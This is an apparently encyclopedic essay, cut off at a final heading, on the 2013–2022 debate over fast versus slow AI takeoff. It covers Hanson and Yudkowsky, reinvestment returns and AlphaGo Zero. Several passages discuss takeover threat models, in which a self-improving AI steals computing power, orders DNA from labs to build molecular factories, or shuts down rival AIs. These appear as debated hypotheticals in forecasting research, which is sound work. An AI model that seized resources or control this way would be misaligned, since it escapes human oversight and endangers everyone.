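# The fast versus slow AI takeoff dispute, 2013 to 2022

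## What was the dispute about, and where did it stand in 2013?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who expect a takeoff have long disagreed about how it would unfold. Some expect a single project to build a system that suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else's, after years in which AI changed little outside the laboratory. Others expect AI systems to grow steadily more useful and firms everywhere to adopt them, so that the world has already changed a great deal by the time anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A small group of researchers argued about this between 2013 and 2022, mostly in blog posts, comment threads and chat logs. They inherited the question from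 a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist.

Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden affects what safety researchers should be doing now. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had followed the 2008 debate as a reader, explained the difference in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If takeoff is gradual, people can see it coming. Researchers can test systems a little below human ability and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to act. But nobody is in charge, and the outcome depends on the usual competition among companies and states. If takeoff is sudden, powerful AI may arrive while most people still think it is thirty years away. Researchers would have to work out how to make it safe beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever runs the first system controls what happens next. Sotala (2016) likewise argued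 in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that if a sudden takeoff is possible, it matters much more to get an AI's values right on the first try.

A gradual takeoff would not necessarily be safe. Alexander quotes Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, who finds it potentially more frightening than a fast one. Plans for handling the first very powerful AI depend on the balance of power staying roughly the same until someone can carry them out, but that balance may keep shifting during a gradual takeoff.

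### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and did most of their arguing there in November and December 2008. Those posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their informal word for one AI improving itself so quickly that it outgrows the rest of the world.

They agreed on more than the title suggests. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would have almost no precedent, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson located the main disagreement in a single probability: the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10. (The second figure is Hanson's reading, and only a floor.)

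Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools each help to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Although Engelbart had the right ideas decades early, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without having become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a single AI or a small team of AIs.

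Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Copying and pasting saves some typing, but most of the work of research happens inside a brain that Engelbart could not alter. Kaj Sotala's summary in the book gives the example of a system that improves one of its components by 50 percent. If that component accounts for 5 percent of the system's performance, the whole gains 2.5 percent, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the component accounts for half, the whole gains 25 percent. An AI rewriting its own thinking would be working on the large component. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on whether such gains would keep leading to further gains.

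He also had reasons for expecting a jump that did not depend on self-improvement. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy, yet only humans built a civilisation, which he took as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold. He also argued that while hominid brains took around five million years to grow fivefold, a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

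To explain why one system would pull ahead, rather than all of them advancing together, Yudkowsky pointed to how AI programmers worked in 2008. They shared published algorithms and raw data, but hardly anyone bought ready-made knowledge to use in a new program. He argued that two AIs of different design would find it hard to exchange what they had learned, and harder still to exchange improvements to their code, so each gain would stay with the system that made it. His observation about programmers no longer holds, because developers now routinely start from a pretrained model whose weights anyone can download.

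Hanson based his view on economic history, in which innovations spread beyond the people who first had them. He counted three events that had suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Each time, the gains had spread more widely than before. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. With farming, he thought the split between farmers who spread out and neighbours who copied them was closer to even. Edinburgh, his example of a place that industrialised early, gained some advantage but did not take over the world.

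Much of the rest of the dispute was about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the many particular things a mind knows how to do. He compared a mind to New York, whose strength lies in thousands of details, so a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function, and he guessed that researchers were perhaps ten major insights short of building one. Developers later got general ability by training AI on enormous quantities of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But they got it in single systems that handle many kinds of work, which fits Yudkowsky's view that people should not expect a population of narrow specialists, human-level only as a group. Hanson had also expected emulations, digital copies of scanned human brains, to arrive before hand-coded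 AI, and machine learning has far outpaced emulations.

The dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to use concepts that researchers had already tested on many cases, and he thought economics had the best ones for reasoning about the growth of broad capabilities. Yudkowsky objected that growth economists had studied only economies run by unmodified human brains, so their models didn't account for researchers themselves becoming faster or better. When Hanson restated his position in February 2013, he granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But he wrote that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had sped up suddenly and sustainably only three times, so one more factor would probably not cause another such speedup. Three events are limited evidence for a forecast, and Hanson himself called the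 resulting prior weak.

The two men also debated in person on 29 June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32, with many more people undecided. Hanson played down his win, saying that contrarians usually win such debates.

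By then the disagreement had less to do with speed than the word "foom" implies. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that growth could become very quick on a world scale, and that the issue was "how local will it be?" Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on a takeoff lasting only a week. He measured time in steps of a 2 GHz processor, which performs about 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. The range from a week to a century is narrow on that scale, and he wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

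He also doubted that spreading the growth across many AIs would protect anyone. Even if the AIs traded improvements, nobody could install them in a human brain, so people would still fall behind. The two men's sharpest disagreement, over whether there would be one winner or many, therefore did not settle whether humans would be safe.

### Who carried it on

The later argument involved a handful of other people and two organisations:

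- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, employed Yudkowsky and published the 2013 book. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, took over from Hanson as the leading gradualist with a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". The label is relative: Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.
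- Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that, among other things, looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology.
- Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, was one of Yudkowsky's main partners in the recorded conversations of 2021.
- Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI by comparing the computing needed to train it with quantities from biology.
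- Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about how one project might come to dominate. He later worked at OpenAI and, according to Lawfare, now directs the AI Futures Project.

### What "fast" and "slow" run together

People in the dispute often used "fast" and "slow" to mean different things. The words could refer to any of three separate questions: how long takeoff lasts in calendar time, whether progress comes in jumps, and whether one project ends up far ahead of the rest.

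In Hanson's own scenario, growth could be fast without any single project owning it, as long as firms kept copying and trading with one another. At Jane Street he talked about a world economy that doubles every month, which is extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

Alexander illustrates how AI could change society within a year without any jump in the underlying curve. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it rises from 66 to 200.

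A project might also come to dominate without any jump. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that a gradual takeoff could give one actor a lead large enough to take control of the world. A few months later he decided that a key argument in the post was flawed, and he explained the mistake and published a repaired version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The distinction between a jump in progress and dominance by one project still holds despite the error, because smooth progress doesn't guarantee that everyone progresses together.

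The best-known definitions from the early period concern only how long takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from when a machine reaches human level to when it becomes radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) explains that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test step by step, while in a fast one the outcome would depend much more on events inside the AI project.

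Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort put into making the system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. He expected effort to grow as investors took notice, and to grow faster once the AI did most of the work of improving itself, a point he called the crossover. He thought difficulty would probably fall. Grace did not think the argument held. The step she found most controversial was the claim that AI near human level would either grow explosively before the crossover or already be close to it.

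A commenter on her summary objected to one of Bostrom's examples, in which a human-level AI quickly learns a great deal by reading the internet. The commenter asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid. Developers of language models did follow that order, training their systems on internet text before the systems reached human level.

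Later writers changed what "slow" meant. In Christiano's 2018 sense, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. It could even bring powerful AI sooner, because useful systems that appear early can help build their successors. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) complained that the usage had wasted a lot of time and would mislead policymakers, who would hear "slow" and assume they had decades. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". By then Christiano's usage had been current for years, and most of the predictions in the dispute rely on it.

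## Can an AI's gains in intelligence pay for further gains?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make this argument quantitative. A more capable AI can use its new ability to improve itself again, and how far it gets depends on how much further intelligence that work produces, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Good's argument leaves the size of these returns open, because a machine that can build a better machine may still be unable to build one that is better by enough to sustain an explosion.

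Yudkowsky counted almost any way for an AI to become more intelligent as reinvestment, whether it rewrote its own code, wrote a successor, built a better chip factory, or earned money to rent servers. He set aside whether governments would step in and whether the AI would want to improve as fast as it could. Neither question matters much if even the fastest possible growth is slow.

### The Chicago reactor

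He started with a nuclear reactor, where the arithmetic of self-sustaining growth is easy to follow. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team produced the first human-made critical fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks on a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The pile's multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons that resulted from one neutron. The number of neutrons shrinks with each generation if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

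At that point k was only 1.0006. At that rate the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double, so the speed of the reaction depends on how long a generation lasts. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come straight from a splitting atom. About 0.6 percent appear later, when the products of fission break down. Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the later ones and could grow only as fast as they arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

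An AI's growth likewise depends on the return from each round of improvement and on how long a round takes. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that multiplies the stake by 1.001 every hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year. He therefore expected an AI to look first for gains in its own code, or in computing power that it could rent at once. New chip factories take years to build, so they would slow growth as the late neutrons do.

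Yudkowsky envied Fermi's understanding, but he did not claim that uranium proves anything about minds. Fermi knew enough about neutrons to predict the change, while someone who had only watched the level rise and settle would have expected it to settle again. Nobody in 2013 understood thinking that well, so Yudkowsky hoped at best for a rough answer about whether k for a self-improving AI is below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

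### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

If k is below 1, the result is what he called an intelligence fizzle. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI might likewise gain only log(w) from putting an amount of work w into improving itself. If it adds each gain to its original work, the next rounds give log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.9078, the second 6.9146 and the third 6.9146 again, so reinvestment adds only about 0.1 percent in total. In such a world, an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth its electricity, since a million copies would achieve only a little more than one.

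A draft of the paper apparently used a different series here, log(w) + log(log(w)) and so on. A commenter on *New report*, Yudkowsky's LessWrong post announcing the paper, noticed that this series breaks down. For w = 1,000, the first four terms are 6.9, 1.9, 0.7 and −0.4, and the next is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. The commenter also doubted that the units made sense. That objection applies to the corrected series too, which adds a gain in performance to a quantity of work as if they were the same kind of thing.

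In an intelligence combustion, k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. People reinvest what they discover and produce, and output has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AIs would join this economy as additional workers, and at first they would be expensive and do a small share of the thinking. Growth would speed up gradually, and any one AI would contribute only a small part of the progress in AI research. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

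Yudkowsky himself expected the intelligence explosion, in which k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. In his scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more computing power, and becomes clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories, and uses those factories to build faster processors. He was unsure how long the early part would take and thought it could take anything from seconds to years.

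A simple equation, which is not in his paper, distinguishes slowing growth from accelerating growth. Suppose an AI's intelligence, I, measured on some scale, improves at the rate dI/dt = I^a, where the exponent a sets how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. The time needed to reach a given level from I = 1 is as follows.

| Exponent | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 | Each doubling takes |
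|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 | 1.4 times as long as the last |
| a = 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | as long as the last |
| a = 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | half as long as the last |

With a = 2 (or any value above 1), I becomes infinite after a finite time, so in reality some physical limit must stop the growth. With a = 1/2, growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. The speed of growth also depends on k. Exponential growth, with a = 1, would still count as an explosion in Yudkowsky's sense if k were large enough for the AI to double its intelligence every day.

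One of Yudkowsky's examples behaves like the bottom row. Moore's law, in the loose sense he used, is that computing speeds double every eighteen months. If the researchers who achieve this ran on the computers they design, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this would happen, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thought the example contained a real hint, because the old pace would continue only if chips became harder to design at just the rate at which the designers sped up, and he saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

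### Chess programs and chips

Chess programs improved through better software as well as more computing power. The gains from computing power alone seem to support the fizzle, because each multiplication of an unchanged program's computing power adds about the same amount to its search depth and to its Elo rating, a score in which a fixed gap between two players means a fixed expected result. To include the gains from software, Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. Rybka reached 3,202 on a desktop processor that performed 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. A gap of 500 points means that the stronger player is expected to score about 95 percent.

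This is decent evidence that better algorithms can bring large gains where more hardware brings small ones, although the ratings come from different sets of opponents. The Elo scale also makes the return on hardware look worse than it would if measured in odds of winning. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds.

Yudkowsky noted that Intel had to spend exponentially more on research to make each generation of processors, but that computing power grew faster than the spending. He thought the returns were much worse in science as a whole. The number of published papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

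He warned against picking a favorite among these curves and declaring that AI will follow it. All of them are true. In his view, they describe different parts of one larger relationship between kinds of investment and kinds of result, and a good theory has to fit them all.

### What brains suggest about returns

Yudkowsky relied most on the example of human evolution. Over millions of years, the same blind process of mutation and selection kept improving the brains of human ancestors. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed drastically. On the figures he used, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and then 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. These three species need not mark equal steps in intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted this and relied instead on the whole record of skulls, tools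 and campfires, which he thought showed steady or slightly accelerating progress.

He also argued from brain size. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use, or if more neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and free the energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He inferred that better "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper electricity can lead people to spend more on lighting.

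The argument indicates the direction of the returns but not their size, because it combines two returns that can't be measured separately from fossils: the thinking gained from a larger brain and the surviving children gained from better thinking. The record does rule out a law under which every step in intelligence needs many times more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough to get from something like a chimpanzee to a human. A separate dispute concerns how much of that gap is due to individual intelligence and how much to culture.

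A more technical objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown much stronger over time. Steady progress could then hide falling returns, because each gain took stronger selection. Yudkowsky answered with population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so among N individuals. For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 768 generations. With a tenth of the advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. So if the benefit of each improvement had collapsed, evolution would nearly have stopped. He admitted that small gains in thinking could still have brought large gains in offspring if people strongly preferred mates who seemed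 even slightly cleverer.

From here he reached his main conclusion by what he called "folding in" the curve. Natural selection put fairly steady pressure on the brain from outside, whereas a self-improving AI is the source of its own improvements and gets better at making them as it improves. So he expected it either to stall, because it is too weak to make useful changes to itself, or to improve faster and faster. Some AIs would sit on the border between these outcomes and improve slowly, but he thought the border was narrow and that they would drift across it.

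The fossil record supports this conclusion only in part. It is evidence that no barrier blocked the growth of intelligence up to the human level. Yudkowsky argued mainly that there is no known reason for further gains to become harder just beyond that level, and that human reasoning has so many known flaws that a better design must be possible. He also assumed that engineers would find the steps easier than natural selection did, and that they would not meet some new difficulty between the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and that of *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledged that such a difficulty was possible, though it would astonish him.

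He was much less sure how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection has no intelligence, but it tried out something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before humans appeared. AI researchers are intelligent but had tried few designs. Neither process had yet set off an explosion in a machine, but an AI with more intelligence than natural selection and more capacity for search than human researchers might do so. His middle guess was that it would take much more than a program that optimises other programs, and significantly less than a fast von Neumann working on many copies of the problem at once. However, he left open that an AI might add little to its own progress until it could do computer science about as well as people, in which case human researchers would have to bring it to that point.

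### Faster minds and more minds

An AI project could use extra computing power to run more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranked better design highest, then size and speed, and quantity lowest. Hanson's model of an economy of copied brains dealt only with quantity, and Yudkowsky thought this made its growth estimates too low. In reply to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible, and that most models have to leave out important things. Yudkowsky agreed, but maintained that the omissions in Hanson's model all biased its estimates in the same direction.

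Speed matters because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. A neuron fires about a hundred times per second, which limits a person to about a hundred consecutive mental steps in that time, while a 2013 processor could perform about a billion consecutive operations. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

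The AI would also spend a lot of time waiting for equipment. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling the speed of every astronomer might not speed up astronomy, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But he also observed that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. In those fields the scientists must be the bottleneck, because otherwise someone would keep the equipment running. He granted that building better instruments could delay an intelligence explosion, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the nuclear pile, but he thought the delay would look short from outside.

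Yudkowsky's main example of a way past the delay was protein structure prediction. He wrote that if it turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology was liable to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, and no such technology followed. This doesn't refute him, because he had in mind a superintelligence, which could use the result in ways that people can't. But he had treated the problem as one that an AI would solve late in an intelligence explosion, and a narrow system largely solved it without one.

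Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess match to illustrate how much adding more people helps. Kasparov played against "The World", an online team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. He won after four months and 62 moves. The voters had several thousand times as many brain cells as Kasparov, but they could share ideas only by talking, and they couldn't copy the skill of their best player. AIs could share ideas more directly and copy skills. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example substantially.

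He extended the point to civilisation as a whole. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to a problem that an AI would care about, though he gave no estimate to support this. Multiplying the activity of one brain by seven billion people gives about 10^26 operations per second, which no AI project could hope to match. But most people are not scientists, scientists spend years learning what others already know, and few of them work on such problems.

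In the comments under *New report*, Yudkowsky guessed that teams of up to five people lose little by working together and that the serious losses begin with hundreds. A reader proposed measuring this by having small teams of rated chess players play against individuals. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had been too quick to blame scientists for slow progress, because the remaining problems are harder. Thousands of people at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, spend decades on results that no small team could produce. If that reader is right, an AI would also face increasingly hard problems, however well its copies worked together.

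### One explosion or many

Knowledge can lead to more knowledge without the most advanced country pulling further ahead every year. Yudkowsky put China's growth at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, and explained that a country that is behind can easily import what others have worked out. But the genes behind larger human brains never spread to chimpanzees, and the gap between the two species kept widening. So even with a k above 1, whether a single AI pulls far ahead of the others depends on how easily its improvements spread.

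One project is more likely to win if few projects are in the lead, if they keep their methods secret, and if, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, their systems are too different to exchange improvements. If progress is also very fast towards the end, a seven-day lead could be enough for the first AI to shut down its rivals. Growth is more likely to be shared if AIs resemble one another and can earn more by selling an innovation than by hoarding it, as Stephen King does with his novels.

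Yudkowsky expected returns so high that one project would pull decisively ahead. He gave an extreme example, which even he found implausible, of a trick that led to superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery. The runner-up would be unlikely to discover it in the same five seconds. But he had also noticed that chess programs improved faster once their authors published the code. This and Hanson's arguments had shifted his view significantly, though only as far as thinking a world of many trading AIs "not completely unthinkable".

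### Mechanisms or precedents

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought computing power should instead rise faster than the trend, because engineers improve the chips and faster engineers would improve them sooner.

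Yudkowsky took the general lesson from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the use of the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The curve was based on years when the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped doing so to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the decisions that produce such a curve, because the curve may not hold when policy changes. His argument gave a general form to Yudkowsky's old objection that economists had studied only unmodified human brains, since a growth curve produced by those brains may not hold for modified ones.

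Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which bases predictions on similar past cases. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by going through this year's plans. From earlier jumps in the growth rate, Hanson inferred that the next economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky replied that the method works for Christmas because one Christmas is much like another, whereas everybody seemed to choose a different set of precedents for AI. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky could see how to test rival claims about causes, but not how to decide between rival sets of precedents. He conceded that a theory full of quantities nobody can observe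 could go wrong in many ways.

Hanson had already answered the charge about precedents in "Foom Debate, Again", a February 2013 restatement of his position, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. He was replying to a comment from the previous June, in which Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had "one true analogy". Hanson denied this, and did not claim that the next jump had to resemble the earlier ones. He argued that somebody has to judge how different a self-improving AI is from other things that grow, and that economics was the best training for this judgement. If AI one day grows by its own efforts, what people learn from it may change economics. Until somebody observes that, he thought, economics should mostly shape how people think about AI growth.

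He had also given reasons to expect low returns from better mind designs. In a 2011 post in the same book, he added to his point about small insights by arguing that supposedly new AI designs are nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and that successes tend to come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. His remark about hardware describes the following decade of AI better than Yudkowsky's expectation that hardware would matter little. But it doesn't settle what happens once AIs do the research, which was the point of invoking Lucas.

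A September post on Econlib (2013) criticized the method of argument more bluntly. It argued that although we can imagine someone clever enough to keep making himself cleverer, observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. The post sided with Hanson about what would happen if superintelligence ever came, but expressed surprise that he took the possibility seriously.

### Objections on LessWrong

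Some readers who commented on the paper disputed the chain-reaction argument itself. One pointed out that money also earns money, so on this model the investor with the highest rate of return should by now own the Earth. Yudkowsky replied that humans had done something similar among the animals, and cited China catching up with Australia. The reader accepted the first example but still knew of no financial organisation that had taken over. The lack of such a takeover fits the paper's distinction between gains that spread and gains that don't, but it means a high k is not enough to predict a single winner.

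The same reader said that log(n) + log(log(n)) fairly described current progress in high-energy physics, and that computing was an outlier because most technologies improve much more slowly for the money spent on them. An AI that needed advances in those other fields would be limited by their slower returns as well as by the returns on improving itself.

The longest argument was about computational complexity, the study of how the computing a problem needs grows with its size. For problems called NP-hard, no known method avoids explosive growth in effort on the worst cases. One commenter thought this should affect forecasts, because protein folding is apparently NP-hard. Yudkowsky answered that nothing that has physically happened can have been NP-hard, so an AI working with real proteins need not solve an NP-hard problem either. Others objected, and he conceded, that the term describes how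 difficulty grows across a whole class of problems and doesn't apply to single events. For example, the shortest route through four cities is easy to find, although the general problem is NP-hard.

A better version of the objection remained. In nature, a given protein only has to fold, while an AI would have to work backwards from a desired effect to a protein that produces it, which could be far harder. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced useful new proteins by changing one amino acid at a time, which it could not have done if useful proteins were scattered at random among the possible ones. This is a good reason to think an AI could find useful designs without an exhaustive search, but it doesn't show how quickly.

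### What became of the formal programme

Yudkowsky did not think that he had settled the question, and the paper ends with a proposal in three steps:

1. Write out each person's position as a set of growth curves that relate investment to results, and state which curves the person believes history has already ruled out.
2. Put the positions into one common model, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which facts cause trouble for each.
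3. Build a model broad enough to contain something like the truth, give simpler curves a higher prior probability, update on the historical evidence, and read off the probability of each outcome.

He expected even the third step to answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions. He was fairly confident that one of the answers would be that an AI can "go FOOM". He thought the whole project would take a doctoral thesis or a funded team, and MIRI set up a private mailing list for people qualified to work on it.

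Nobody appears to have completed the programme in this form. Later in 2013, MIRI published a report by Katja Grace on progress in six areas of algorithms. She found that better algorithms had contributed between half as much as better hardware and about the same amount, which is less than Yudkowsky's view that software dominates would suggest. The participants in the takeoff dispute argued mostly in prose and seldom wrote down the curves they had in mind.

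Researchers later estimated the returns to AI software research, using the kind of growth economics that Hanson had recommended. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AIs do all the research and nothing else holds them up, progress accelerates when this figure is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, which is the same boundary as a = 1 in the equation above. Epoch's estimates for different kinds of software fell on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. In 2025 another research group, Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, centred on about 1.2. The central figure points to acceleration, but the range extends well below 1. AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and better software alone doesn't supply more chips, so a figure slightly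 above 1 may not be enough for progress to accelerate.

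## Was AlphaGo Zero evidence for a fast takeoff?

Until 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson based their arguments mostly on brains, chips and economic history. In October of that year, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for a fast takeoff.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by checking every continuation. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.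 In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Both versions began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) explains the method. A single neural network takes the current position and the moves leading up to it, and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a forecast of who will win.

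Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average forecast for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus, which is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network makes a forecast for it, and the program updates the averages along the path. The moves that the search visits most often are usually much better than the network's first choices.

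The training method takes advantage of this difference. The program plays against itself and stores, for each position, how the search divided its visits among the moves (π) and who eventually won (z). It then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss function penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. A new version of the network generated the training games only if it beat the current best in more than 55 percent of 400 test games.

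The program started from random play. After 36 hours, it passed the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, which reached an Elo rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals that January, was rated 4,858, and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero still relied on some built-in knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

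Yudkowsky opens his post about AlphaGo Zero by saying that it uses 4 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. The program played its matches on a single machine with 4 TPUs, but training took far more hardware. DeepMind used 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and 19 servers just to adjust the network, and additional hardware to generate the games. At about 0.4 seconds per move and 150 moves per game, generating 4.9 million games one at a time would take more than nine years, so DeepMind had to run over a thousand searches at once to finish in three days. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero, the next program in the series.

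### Yudkowsky's argument

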